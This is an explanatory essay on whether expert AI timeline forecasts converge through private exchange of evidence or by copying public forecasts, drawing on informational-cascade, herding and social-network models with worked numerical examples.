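# Do expert AI timeline forecasts converge through private exchange or by copying public forecasts?

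## The question and four ways forecasts can come to agree

An AI timeline is a person's forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. For most forecasters that level is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the work humans do. People use these forecasts to decide what to research, which careers to train for and how urgently governments should act. Forecasts within one research group or circle of friends are often close together, while those of different groups can be decades apart. Members of a group may agree because they have shown one another good evidence in conversation, or because they have all read the same two or three published forecasts and drifted towards them, and it is hard to tell from outside which has happened.

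### What a timeline states

Most forecasters report a median year, the year by which they think it 50% likely that AGI will exist. Others give a probability by a date, such as 25% by 2030. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which AI Impacts ran with 2,778 published AI researchers, used both forms. It asked some respondents for the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and others for the chance 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. AI Impacts then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The headline date is the year in which the average curve crosses 50%, so it need not be any respondent's own median.

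A forecast given as a single year also doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is. Toby Ord's *Broad timelines* (2026) gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo thinks 2028 is the most likely year for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will arrive by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Two people with quite different medians can therefore agree about most of the range.

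The definition of AGI can change a forecast more than any argument about AI does. AI Impacts asked some researchers when unaided machines could "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and got 2047. It asked others when machines could do the same for every occupation, and got 2116. This seems odd, since an occupation is made up of tasks. The gap appeared again in the next round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the new dates as 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, and reports that the survey team does not know why they differ so much.

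Two forecasts can also seem to agree when one is conditional and the other is not. In spring 2026, members of a standing expert panel estimated the chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then the year in which that will happen if it does. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median answers of 80% and 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065 on the same condition. If these were one person's views, the unconditional probability would be 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% by 2050 and 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% by 2065. That person's unconditional median would fall between the two years, so the 2050 figure is not comparable with another forecaster's unconditional median.

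### One researcher, four routes

Ines, a hypothetical researcher, has a median forecast for AI of 2040 in January. By June her median is 2033, and most of the people she works with are also near 2033. This could have happened in at least four ways.

**Private exchange.** Over dinner, a friend at an AI company tells Ines about an unpublished experiment in which an AI system carried out a two-week research project and needed help twice. Ines had assumed that AI systems couldn't do projects of that length until the mid-2030s. She drops that assumption and revises her estimate to 2033. Her colleagues have had similar conversations. Outsiders see the new dates but don't know about the experiment.

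**Copying a public forecast.** Ines reads a well-known report with a median of 2032. She decides that its authors have thought about the matter far longer than she has, and moves her own forecast most of the way to theirs. Everyone else in the office does the same. People who copy a published date may even copy a view that the forecaster has already given up. *AI 2027* took its title year from Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, a co-author explained in the discussion of Ord's essay. The co-author said that Kokotajlo had moved to 2028 before publication, but that rewriting a nearly finished draft would have been a lot of work.

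**A common shock.** In March a company releases a model that does things Ines had not expected before 2028. She and her colleagues each revise their forecasts independently. Something like this may have happened in early 2026. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) charts people who had published at least two dated forecasts, and everyone who revised between January and April 2026 had moved to an earlier year. Shared news would produce that pattern, but so would copying. The chart's author, himself a forecaster, admits to some copying, since he treats other people's past revisions as evidence that he should revise too.

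**Selection.** Ines's own modelling work independently brings her median down to 2033. Her old team thinks this is silly. She applies to a group whose members already expect AGI in the early 2030s, and they hire her partly because she does too. Selection caused her agreement with her new colleagues, but not the fall in her median, which came before she had contact with them. Selection can also shift a group's median without any member changing their forecast, if the people who leave had later dates than the people who join. It can affect surveys too. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* mentions a median of 2030 among those who took its online forecasting survey, for AI better than humans at every cognitive task. That is twelve years earlier than AI Impacts' date for all tasks. Some of the gap must come from the definition, but people who seek out a survey about fast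 AI progress are not a random sample. The AI Impacts sample may lean the other way. As Portfolio notes, it probably under-represents staff of the leading AI companies, who publish less and less at the venues the organisers used to find participants.

In practice, these routes overlap. A friend at dinner may repeat a figure from a public report, and that figure may itself be the result of months of private conversation. Most people hear about a model release along with someone's opinion of what it means, and whose opinion they hear depends on which group they joined.

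In one small example of this, a commenter under Sam Clarke's *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022) recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people had told him AI would soon pass a certain threshold. When he asked why, they said that smart people they trusted were saying so. He talked to a couple of those people, who said they had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. As far as he could trace them, these were mostly one opinion repeated. This is a single person's memory, and he no longer remembers what the threshold was, though he does remember that Hassabis was right and that AI passed it about a year later.

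### Passing on a reason, passing on a number

What Ines can learn from the dinner depends more on what her friend tells her than on whether the conversation is private. If the friend describes the experiment, Ines can ask how the company chose the project, decide that it was unusually easy, and move her forecast by two years instead of seven. If the friend says only "I'm at 2032 now", Ines learns only that somebody believes it. She can't tell whether the friend has seen something new or has read the same report she has. The same is true of public forecasts. A reader may work through a report's model and change her mind about one of its inputs, or she may skip to the date.

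Deference is moving towards someone's view because of who holds it, without assessing the reasons. An independent impression is the view a person would hold with no deference at all, based only on evidence and arguments. The phrase comes from a 2008 discussion on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. According to the forum encyclopedia entry *Independent impression*, a reader complained that there was no accepted name for a person's opinion before factoring in everyone else's, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested this one. In Michael Aird's *Independent impressions* (2021), the impression may draw on other people's reasons, so far as one knows them, but not on the mere fact that they hold the view. Aird contrasts it with the all-things-considered belief, which also takes that fact into account, as he thinks it probably should.

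Deference can be reasonable. Someone who has spent an afternoon on the question would be foolish to ignore people who have spent five years on it. But it is hard to tell whether you are deferring or judging for yourself. Another commenter under Clarke's post suspected that when an expert gives technical reasons why AGI is some number of years away, listeners often think they are weighing the reasons when they are really using them as an excuse to defer. The expert may also leave out the counterarguments. A commenter on Ord's essay, who puts 50% on full automation of AI research within five years, says he usually states odds close to his non-deferring view to avoid feeding "deference cascades". He adds that he cannot fully separate that view from his deferring one, because his views came out of talking to a wide range of people.

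Whether forecasts were reached independently matters once people start learning from each other's stated dates. Suppose Ines thinks AGI by 2033 is as likely as not, odds of 1 to 1, and one well-informed opinion in favour should double her odds. Three colleagues tell her they expect it by 2033. If each reached that view separately, her odds should rise to 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. If all three took it from the same report, she should count them as one opinion, and her odds should rise only to 2 to 1, or 67%. Treating opinions that rest on one source as separate evidence is double counting. It can happen even when the colleagues are honest and careful, if they don't mention where the date came from.

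### How the worry arose

AI forecasters were arguing about this by the early 2020s. In a thread on the forum LessWrong, *What will the twenties look like if AGI is 30 years away*, the person asking the question called any timeline of more than 20 years "long". Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected that the label made a fairly radical position sound like the consensus. The most thorough public investigation at the time, a report by Ajeya Cotra, had a median about 35 years away, and surveys of machine learning experts gave later dates still. Presenting short timelines as the norm, with almost no solid public defence of them, made him worry about information cascades. (Loosely, a cascade is a run of people following one another's visible views instead of their own evidence.)

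His opponent agreed that cascades were a big problem, but thought they were making people's timelines too long rather than too short. He had polled readers of an earlier post, and the dates based on their own models were notably earlier than their all-things-considered dates. He said that people who expected AGI within 15 years often kept quiet about it, or were evasive about their arguments, because they thought the arguments were dangerous to spread. He added that there was a stigma against sounding crazy. He called the first two points weak evidence, which is certainly true of a poll of one's own readers. But suspecting that forecasters copy dates is not enough to tell whether those dates are too early or too late. The two agreed to give numbers instead of saying "short" and "long". They remembered the median of Cotra's report differently, one as 2050 and the other as 2055. Ngo looked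 it up and found 2055, but did not know what had changed.

In October 2022, Clarke raised a broader version of this worry. He suspected that few of the people who report timelines have formed independent impressions, and that everyone was treating everyone else's views as independent when they might all come from the same ten or so people. If so, the community would be more confident than its evidence justified, and the people who talk to each other most would converge for no good reason. He launched a survey to find out whom people defer to.

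### Fifty forecasters, two opinions

How much a shared source costs can be worked out. Suppose *n* forecasters each make errors of the same typical size, with variance *s*², and that the errors of any two of them have correlation *r*. Averaging cancels the part of the error that is peculiar to each person and leaves the part they share, so the variance of the average is

*s*² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

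If the forecasters were independent, *r* would be zero and the variance would be *s*²/*n*. Ask how many independent forecasters would do as well as the actual group, and the answer is the effective number of independent opinions:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With fifty forecasters and *r* = 0.5 this is 50/25.5, or about 1.96. Fifty people are worth about two. Recruiting more of them hardly helps, because the number can never rise above 1/*r*: a thousand forecasters with the same correlation are still worth slightly less than two. At *r* = 0.1 the fifty are worth about eight and a half. (The formula assumes equal error sizes and a plain average. Real groups will depart from both.)

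The formula does not identify the cause of the correlation, so the cause needs separate study. Suppose fifty forecasters are each typically off by 12 years, with *r* = 0.1. Their average is then typically off by about 4 years. If two-thirds of them adopt the date of one forecaster who is no better than the rest, the correlation rises to about 0.5, nobody has learned anything, and the average is typically off by almost 9 years. If they instead spend a month showing each other real evidence, the correlation might also rise to 0.5, but with each person's typical error cut to 5 years. The average would then typically be off by about 3.6 years, a little better than at the start. The effective number falls to two in both cases.

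Nobody can measure these errors for AGI until it arrives, so a tight cluster of dates could come from small errors or from shared ones. Shorter-range forecasts suggest that shared error is a real possibility. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events), AI experts, the general public and Todd himself had all expected slower progress than occurred. Mostly only the leaders of AI companies had expected faster progress, and they were not far off. The other groups' agreement was therefore misleading, but it doesn't prove that they copied one another. They may have watched the same slow years and drawn the same wrong conclusion.

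## Theory: when people copy what others have publicly said

Economists have studied this kind of copying since the early 1990s. Their best-known result is that honest, sensible and moderately well-informed people can all follow the first two of them to speak, and all be wrong. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch derived this result in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992) for people who decide in turn whether to adopt or reject something. Abhijit Banerjee independently developed a similar model, published the same year.

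### Two speakers decide for everyone

Suppose AGI will come either soon or late, and that both look equally likely at the start. The people in an office announce "soon" or "late", one after another. Each has a private signal, a piece of evidence that points to the truth with probability *p* = 0.7, independently of the others' signals. Everyone hears the earlier announcements but not the evidence behind them. Each person announces the answer they think is more likely, and tosses a coin if the two seem equally likely.

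Say AGI will in fact come soon. The first speaker has only her signal to go on, so she says "soon" with probability 0.7. The second can work out her signal from her answer. If his own signal agrees, he repeats what she said. If it conflicts, the two cancel and he tosses the coin. The chances after two people are therefore:

- both say "soon": 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595
- both say "late": 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195
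- they differ: 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.21

Ines, the hypothetical researcher, speaks third, after two people have said "soon". Two "soons" are about three times as likely if AGI is coming soon (0.595 against 0.195), so she starts from odds of 3 to 1. Her own signal points to "late", which multiplies the odds by 0.3/0.7, reducing them to about 1.3 to 1. "Soon" is still more likely, so she says "soon", as she would have done whatever her signal was. This is an informational cascade, a state in which people's visible choices no longer depend on their own evidence. The fourth person learns nothing from Ines's answer and faces the same 3 to 1 odds that she did. The hundredth person also faces those odds, even though ninety-nine people seem to agree by then.

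If the first two speakers differ, they must have had opposite signals, and the third starts afresh. Each pair of speakers has a 0.21 chance of leaving the matter open in this way, so after ten people the chance that no cascade has begun is 0.21⁵, or about 0.0004. In the long run the probability of a correct cascade is

*p*(*p* + 1) / (2(1 − *p* + *p*²)),

which for *p* = 0.7 is 0.595/0.79, or 0.753. About one cascade in four is wrong.

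Copying makes poor use of the office's evidence. Someone who ignored everybody else would be wrong 30% of the time, and seeing colleagues' earlier choices lowers that only to 25%. If fifty-one people shared their signals and went with the majority, they would be wrong fewer than two times in a thousand. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare the cascade with a version in which people can see earlier signals as well as earlier choices. In that version, a person who follows the majority still reveals her contrary signal, and enough contrary signals will eventually change the group's choice.

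The order in which people speak can change what the group concludes. Two "soon" signals followed by two "late" ones can send everyone to "soon", and the same four signals in reverse can send everyone to "late". Having a slightly better expert speak first makes the group less accurate. If the first speaker's signal is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%, the second speaker should always defer to her, and so should everyone after him. The group is then wrong 29% of the time, compared with 25% if everyone's signal were right 70% of the time. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review of thirty years of this work, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) point out that judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in inverse order of seniority. An office that wanted to learn from its junior forecasters could likewise ask its most famous forecaster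 last.

Wrong cascades also fall from about 25% to about 16% if people who are torn always announce their own signal instead of tossing a coin, because the early answers then carry more evidence. The commenter on Toby Ord's essay who states odds close to his non-deferring view is doing roughly this. He loses no accuracy by doing so when he is torn, but otherwise he gives up some of his own accuracy for the benefit of whoever speaks next.

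### Labels, probabilities and years

The others can't learn Ines's evidence because she can say only one of two words. Suppose the speakers instead give a probability for "soon". The first has a signal for "soon" and says 70%. The second says about 84% if his signal agrees and 50% if it conflicts, so everyone can tell which signal he had. If he says 84%, Ines, whose signal conflicts, says 70%, and the fourth speaker can tell what her signal was. The group learns as quickly as if its members had pooled their evidence.

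Lee's *On the convergence of informational cascades* (1993) gives the general condition under which a sequence of choices settles on the right one. It follows, as Bikhchandani and colleagues explain in the 2021 review, that wrong cascades can always arise if people must choose from separate options. But if people can choose any point on a scale, and each small difference in their evidence shifts their choice a little, later observers can work out that evidence from the choices, and cascades don't form.

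The same reasoning applies to years. Suppose each person's evidence points to some year, all the evidence is equally good, and each speaker correctly averages her own evidence with that of everyone before her. If the ninth speaker says 2035 and the tenth says 2036, a careful listener can calculate that the tenth speaker's own evidence pointed to 10 × 2036 − 9 × 2035 = 2045. Stating a year therefore prevents a strict cascade. Saying only "short timelines" may not, since a person whose date has moved from 2031 to 2036 can keep using that label. Richard Ngo and his opponent on LessWrong therefore had good reason to switch from "short" and "long" to numbers.

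But people round their dates. The fiftieth speaker in this sequence should move the date by only a fiftieth of the gap between her evidence and the consensus. If her evidence points ten years later than everyone else's, her date should move by about ten weeks, so she will probably state the same year as the person before her. The gap would have to exceed 25 years to shift a date rounded to the nearest year. She would therefore give the same answer for a wide range of evidence, which the 2021 review calls a partial cascade.

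Adding a few more labels doesn't reliably help either. Bikhchandani and colleagues worked out what happens when people choose among evenly spaced answers between 0 and 1, the truth is either 0 or 1, and the penalty is the square of the error. With three answers and signals that are right 70% of the time, the first speaker picks the middle answer whatever her signal, because the expected penalty is 0.25, against 0.30 for following the signal. Everyone after her does the same, so the group learns nothing. Adding "medium timelines" to "short" and "long" could have this effect. Offering five answers instead of three cuts the typical long-run error from 0.5 to below 0.2. But 49 answers are no better than three when signals are right only 51% of the time, and evidence about when AGI will arrive may well be that weak.

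Banerjee's model shows that people can still copy each other on a fine scale if near misses are not rewarded. The right answer can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and people may choose any point, but only an exact hit counts. Some people have no signal, and the rest have one that is either exactly right or pure noise, without knowing which. A point chosen by an earlier speaker has some chance of being exactly right, whereas a point slightly to one side is almost certainly worthless. So people copy the point exactly, even when it is wrong. A contest that rewarded only the exact year of AGI would encourage this, but forecasters usually get some credit for being close.

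### How strong anyone's evidence can be

The cascade also requires private signals of limited strength. In the office example, no signal can shift the odds by more than 7 to 3, and two matching announcements have already shifted them further than that. If one person in a thousand had evidence that shifted the odds by 100 to 1, such a person would eventually speak up against a wrong consensus, and listeners would know that she had a strong reason. According to the 2021 review, *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (Smith and Sørensen, 2000) shows more generally that people choosing between two options eventually learn the truth if and only if private signals are unbounded, meaning that arbitrarily strong signals occasionally occur in favor of each option.

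An employee of an AI company who has watched an unreleased system do a month's research unaided may have a nearly decisive signal that AGI is near. It is harder to think of an equally strong signal that AGI is far away. But *Observational Learning with Ordered States* (Kartik, Lee and Rappoport, 2021) shows that when the possible answers come in an order, as years do, learning can be possible without anyone being nearly certain of a single answer. Roughly, some people must have evidence that all but rules out the earlier answers, and others must have evidence that all but rules out the later ones.

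Even with unbounded signals, learning can be so slow that it makes little practical difference. Everyone may start giving the same answer, although each would have dissented on strong enough evidence. Smith and Sørensen's 1996 version of their paper distinguishes this from a cascade and finds that people can settle on one answer without a cascade ever beginning. Herrera and Hörner (2010) write in *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for Information Cascades* that the repeated action is "never a foregone conclusion", so an observer still learns a little each time someone repeats it. An outsider would find it very hard to tell such a group from one that had stopped learning.

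Smith and Sørensen found that when people's preferences differ, a group can reach a point where people of each type keep splitting between two choices forever, and nobody learns anything decisive from the history of those choices. Different definitions of AGI could have a similar effect. When a colleague says "late", Ines may not know whether he has evidence that AGI is far off or a demanding definition of it.

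### Leaving the work to others

The models so far assume that everyone receives a signal without effort. But making an independent forecast of AI progress may take months, while reading a published one takes a minute. Ali (2016), in *Social Learning with Endogenous Information*, analyses people who must put effort into getting evidence, and who won't do so if it can't change their minds. If people choose between coarse options, the group goes on learning only if some of them can always get, with arbitrarily little effort, evidence strong enough to overturn the public record. If they can make fine adjustments, any informative evidence is enough, but some of them must still be able to get it with almost no effort. So if finding out anything new about AI takes everyone at least a week, the group eventually stops learning, however precise its stated dates are, because the dates can't reveal evidence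 that nobody has gathered.

*Phase coexistence in a forecasting game* (Curty and Marsili, 2006) models an extreme case of copying. Each forecaster either looks for evidence or copies the majority of a random sample of others. While there are few copiers, they do better than the people they copy, since a majority is more reliable than one person. That attracts more copiers, until copying no longer has an advantage. By then nearly everyone copies, and the population is wrong as often as one person with a single piece of evidence. In simulations with forecasts on a continuous scale, this happened when about 98% were copying, and the forecasters agreed with each other five to ten times more closely than with the outcome. The model exaggerates herding because its forecasters can't combine evidence with copying, as most people do. But it shows that making forecasts numerical doesn't by itself prevent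 herding.

### Forgetting that earlier speakers copied too

The careful listener could work out that the tenth speaker's evidence pointed to 2045 only by knowing how much of that speaker's date came from the earlier nine, and most listeners don't make this calculation. In *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings* (2010), Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin study people who treat each statement as if it reflected only the speaker's own evidence. They show that these people can become almost certain of something false, even in settings where fully rational people would learn the truth.

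In a version with dates, each speaker averages all the dates heard so far with the year suggested by her own evidence, counting each as one piece of evidence. The second date is therefore half the first speaker's evidence and half the second's. The third speaker averages the first date, the second date and her own evidence. Since the second date already includes half of the first speaker's evidence, that evidence has a weight of 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2 in the third date, and the second speaker's has 1/6. In general, the *k*th speaker's evidence has a weight of 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)) in all later dates, which gives 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on. However many people speak after the first, half the final date comes from the first speaker's evidence. If her evidence pointed to 2030 and everyone else's to 2045, the group would settle between 2037 and 2038.

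In the previous section's example, each forecaster's own evidence is typically off by 12 years. The fiftieth person's date would typically be off by about 6.5 years, which is as accurate as the average of three or four independent forecasts. She would think it far more accurate, expecting an error of about 1.7 years if she believes she has averaged fifty independent pieces of evidence.

Naive herding therefore predicts that dates will stay close to the earliest prominent forecast and that stated ranges will narrow as more people join in. Each person uses her own evidence and reports her real view, which is why this form of copying is so hard for the forecasters themselves to notice. Sam Clarke suspected something close to this in 2022.

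### Protecting a reputation

A forecaster may also state a date he doesn't believe. *Herd Behavior and Investment*, by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein (1990), models managers who may imitate an earlier manager to improve their own reputation for ability, as Bikhchandani and colleagues summarise it. Imitation helps because able people tend to reach the same correct view, while less able people make differing errors, so disagreement between two colleagues suggests that one of them is less able.

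Suppose, for example, that half of forecasters are able and always see whether AGI is coming soon or late, the other half guess, and no forecaster knows which kind he is. An audience hears two forecasts and assumes both are honest. If they match, the chance that the second forecaster is able rises from 50% to 60%. If they differ, it falls to 33%. A forecaster who cares mainly about his standing will therefore repeat the first forecast even when his own evidence conflicts with it. If the audience realises that he would do this anyway, a match leaves the chance at 50%. He still copies, because dissent may lower it to 33%.

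Most forecasts are eventually tested against the outcome, which separates skilled forecasters from lucky ones. An AGI forecast may not be tested for decades, and until then agreement with other forecasters is one of the few things an audience can judge by. The theory predicts that signed forecasts should be closer together than anonymous ones, and that people should say different things in private than in public. Ngo's opponent claimed something similar about people who expected AGI soon. But a startling date attracts more attention than a familiar one, so forecasters who want to be noticed may exaggerate their disagreement.

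### Wanting to match other people

Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, consider people who want to be right and also want to be close to the average of what everyone else does. Researchers who must plan a joint project or agree on a budget have some reason to want both, even if they don't care about reputation. Everyone sees a public signal, and each person also has a private one. The public signal is both evidence about the truth and a clue to what others will say.

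Let *r*, between 0 and 1, be the weight a person puts on matching others, *α* the precision of the public signal (one over its variance) and *β* the precision of the private one. A person who cared only about the truth would give the public signal a weight of *α*/(*α* + *β*). In Morris and Shin's equilibrium the weight is

*α* / (*α* + (1 − *r*)*β*),

which is larger whenever *r* is above zero. Suppose a public report says 2032, Ines's private evidence says 2044, and the two are equally reliable. If she only wants to be right she says 2038. If she cares equally about matching (*r* = 1/2), the report gets two-thirds of the weight and she says 2036. Her colleagues lean the same way, so their dates bunch more tightly around the report than their evidence warrants.

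The 2021 review lists Morris and Shin's paper among the settings in which more information can leave people worse off. A more precise public report pulls people further away from their private evidence, which can do more harm than the added precision does good. This happens only when *r* is above 1/2 and *β*/*α* exceeds 1/((2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*)), which follows from the formula for the average error. That expression is never smaller than 8, so the private evidence must be more than eight times as precise as the public report. Probably few AI forecasters are in this position. People put excess weight on public reports whenever they want to match each other at all, even if this condition isn't met.

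### A source that many people consult

People can also give the same answer because they asked the same adviser. *AI in Information Cascades* (Wang, 2026) extends the 1992 model to include an AI system that gives the same signal to everyone who consults it, while everyone else has an independent signal. Observers see what each person chose but not whether that person used the AI. The shared signal makes runs of identical answers more likely, an effect Wang calls echo-herding. Rational observers discount these runs because they know a run may be one signal repeated. Wang calls this echo-discount.

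Both effects appear in a simple case with two people who answer without hearing each other, where every signal is right 70% of the time. If their signals are certain to be independent, they agree 58% of the time, and their agreement favors their answer by about 5.4 to 1. If each has a 50% chance of having used the shared source, they agree about 69% of the time, but their agreement favors their answer by only about 3.8 to 1. An observer who doesn't know about the source will still use 5.4 to 1.

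The net effect over the full sequence depends on how accurate the shared signal is and how many people use it. If it is less accurate than the independent signals, the people who have it start following the crowd early, and it never becomes public. If people who are torn toss a coin, a small number of people with the shared signal makes wrong cascades rarer than in the original model, because the discount delays the point at which everyone starts copying. Wrong cascades become more common once more than half of people use the shared signal. If people who are torn follow their own signals instead, the shared signal makes wrong cascades more common however many people use it.

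If the AI that people share is very accurate, its signal eventually becomes public, because someone who has it will contradict the crowd and everyone will understand why. When people's independent signals are right 70% of the time, the group ends up following the AI if it is right more than about 84.5% of the time, and is then wrong exactly as often as the AI. Wang says that the wisdom of the crowd disappears, but there wasn't much of it in the original cascade. A group that follows an AI that is wrong 10% of the time does better than one that follows its first two speakers. At intermediate levels of accuracy, improving the AI can make the group worse. In an example where a tenth of people use it, the group's error rate jumps by three or four percentage points at certain levels of AI accuracy.

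Wang set out these results in slides dated May 2026, which give the propositions without full proofs, and a full paper does not appear to be public yet. Wang mentions competing AI systems and imperfectly correlated signals as future work, and both would matter in practice. A widely read timelines report could take the AI's place in the model, provided that outsiders can't tell who relied on it.

### How easily new evidence would break the agreement

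A strict cascade could describe labels and yes-or-no choices, such as whether to call one's timelines short or leave a degree to work on AI, but it poorly describes people who publish dates with reasons. If a cascade did form, weak evidence could break it. Ines faced odds of only 1.3 to 1 when she went against her own signal, so a public signal against the cascade that was right just 57% of the time would be enough to make the next speaker use her own evidence again. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that when private signals are right 75% of the time, an average of ten public signals per thousand people raises the chance of being in a correct cascade from 81% to 98%. But a group this fragile can also change its answer too often. In one example in the 2021 review, the right answer has a 5% chance of having changed, but the group's answer reverses with a probability of more than 9%, because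 the possibility of a change makes people look at their own evidence again.

People who leave the work to others, or who all consult one source, will change their forecasts when the source's forecast changes. A published correction can shift the shared forecast within days. Evidence that the source's authors overlook may have no effect for a long time, since few others are checking. Observers who know that these people rely on one source should abandon the shared forecast more readily, because they never counted each person's agreement as separate evidence.

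When people want to match one another, how evidence reaches them matters more than how good it is. Everyone reacts too strongly to a new public report, while Ines reacts too weakly to private evidence that is just as good. Reputational herding also holds back private evidence, and it can completely hide changes of mind, so many people may have moved to a new date before any of them says so. A respected forecaster who revises first, or a model release that makes revising look normal, could then set off a large shift in public forecasts that has little to do with that week's evidence.

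Naive herders are the slowest to respond to new evidence. Suppose fifty people have settled on 2035, and a public study as informative as five people's evidence points to 2045. People who know that their consensus is worth only about three and a half independent opinions should move almost six years. Naive herders treat it as fifty independent opinions and move less than one year. *Informational Herding with Model Misspecification* (Bohren, 2014) shows something similar in a more general setting: people with a mistaken model of how others process information can persist in poor choices even when public information contradicts them. The published forecasters who revised their AI timelines in early 2026 all moved to earlier dates within four months. Confident naive herders should have been slower to do so unless the news was very strong, so this counts a little against naive herding as the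 whole explanation of AI timelines.

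## Theory: how beliefs spread through conversation networks

In the models described so far, people speak in turn and usually only once. But colleagues discuss AI timelines many times, and each of them hears only some of the others. In 1974, the statistician Morris DeGroot published a simple model of repeated discussion, in which people average the estimates they hear from each other in every round.

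### Averaging what your colleagues think

Suppose Ines gives a fixed weight to each person she listens to, including herself, and the weights add up to 1. Her next date is the weighted average of the dates those people hold now. Everyone else does the same with their own weights. Let *T*ᵢⱼ be the weight that person *i* gives to person *j*, let *T* be the matrix of all these weights, and let **p**(*t*) be the list of everyone's dates after *t* rounds. Then

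**p**(*t*) = *T* **p**(*t* − 1) = *T*ᵗ **p**(0).

Golub and Jackson (2010) show in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* that everyone ends up with the same date if each person's view can reach every other person, directly or through intermediaries, and at least one person gives some weight to their own previous date. Without the second condition, two people who start at 2030 and 2045 and each adopt the other's last date would swap dates forever.

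The final date is a weighted average of the dates people started with. Person *j*'s weight in it, called her influence, is *s*ⱼ, where the influences add up to 1 and satisfy

*s*ⱼ = Σᵢ *s*ᵢ*T*ᵢⱼ, or in matrix form *s* = *sT*.

So a person is influential if influential people listen to her. (Google's original method of ranking web pages used a similar calculation, with links in place of attention.)

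Three researchers start with forecasts of 2030, 2035 and 2046, and each gives all three forecasts equal weight. After one round they agree on the average, 2037, and stay there. Each researcher has an influence of one third, and the shared forecast still reflects everyone's evidence.

### A published forecast enters the conversation

Now suppose there is also a published forecast of 2030, which never changes. In every round each researcher gives it 10% weight and divides the other 90% equally among the three of them. Their average date, *m*, then follows

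*m*(*t*) = 0.9 × *m*(*t* − 1) + 0.1 × 2030,

so its distance from 2030 shrinks by a tenth each round. It starts at 7 years and after ten rounds is 7 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 2.4 years, which puts the average at about 2032.4. It ends at 2030. The three researchers' own evidence eventually has no effect at all, although they give it nine times as much weight as the report in every round.

Golub and Jackson's general result explains why. The report can be treated as a fourth member of the group whose estimate never changes. When all the other members give weight to that estimate, directly or indirectly, it alone determines where their estimates settle.

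The researchers needn't all read the report. Suppose only one of them does, giving it the same 10%, while the other two just average the three researchers' dates. This is how the group's average moves in each case:

| Rounds | Nobody reads the report | One reads it | All three read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2037 | 2037 | 2037 |
| 1 | 2037 | 2036.8 | 2036.3 |
| 10 | 2037 | 2035.0 | 2032.4 |
| 20 | 2037 | 2033.6 | 2030.9 |
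| 50 | 2037 | 2031.3 | 2030.0 |

If only one of the three reads the report, the group still ends at 2030, only more slowly. The other two could truthfully tell an interviewer that they have never opened the report and got their dates from talking to colleagues, even though the date they heard came from the public report. An observer who knew that the three talk constantly, and that their dates moved together after they talked, might wrongly conclude that they had converged through private exchange of evidence.

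It is just as easy to mistake private influence for copying a public report. If each researcher instead gives 10% weight to the same friend at an AI company, who never changes her mind because she has strong unpublished evidence for 2030, the dates follow exactly the same path. The researchers' source therefore can't be identified from the dates. It may become identifiable later, if the report changes and the friend's forecast doesn't. If the report moved to 2034 once the group had settled at 2030, a group that relied on it would move to about 2032.6 over the next ten rounds.

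Few real groups would reach the published date. Even if everyone reads the report, half the original gap remains after about six and a half rounds. If a round is a month of conversation, ten rounds take most of a year, and in that time new models come out and forecasters revise their reports. The early rounds of the example are therefore more realistic than its end.

### Mistaking repetition for evidence

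Giving the report 10% weight may be sensible the first time. A single round of averaging combines the evidence correctly if people's errors are independent and normally distributed and the weights match the quality of each source. The researchers should move to 2036.3 and stop, but they read the same report again the next month and give it another 10%. After ten rounds, its total weight is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, though no new evidence has arrived.

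In *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) call this failure to allow for repetition "persuasion bias". Naive herding is a similar error, except that each person speaks only once. When people talk repeatedly, Ines can even mistake her own earlier opinion for new support after a friend partly adopts it and repeats it to her.

The bias makes influence depend on a person's place in the network as well as on how good her evidence is. Brandts, Giritligil and Weber (2015), in *An experimental study of persuasion bias and social influence in networks*, work this out for four people, whom they later put in a laboratory. Everyone's starting evidence is equally good, and people give equal weight to everyone they hear, including themselves:

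- Person 1 hears person 4.
- Person 2 hears persons 1 and 3.
- Person 3 hears all the others.
- Person 4 hears persons 1 and 3.

Persons 1 to 4 have influences of 38%, 7%, 19% and 36%. Persons 3 and 4 each have two listeners, but person 4 has almost twice the influence because one of his listeners is person 1, whom everybody hears. If person 1 starts at 2030 and the others at 2045, the group settles at about 2039. If only person 2 starts at 2030, it settles at about 2044. Pooling the four pieces of evidence properly would give 2041 in either case.

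In this network, persuasion bias gives some people's evidence more weight than it deserves but makes the average only slightly less accurate. If each person's evidence is typically off by 12 years, an equally weighted average of the four is typically off by 6 years, and the biased average by about 6.7. The bias would reduce accuracy far more if one of the four had nearly all the influence.

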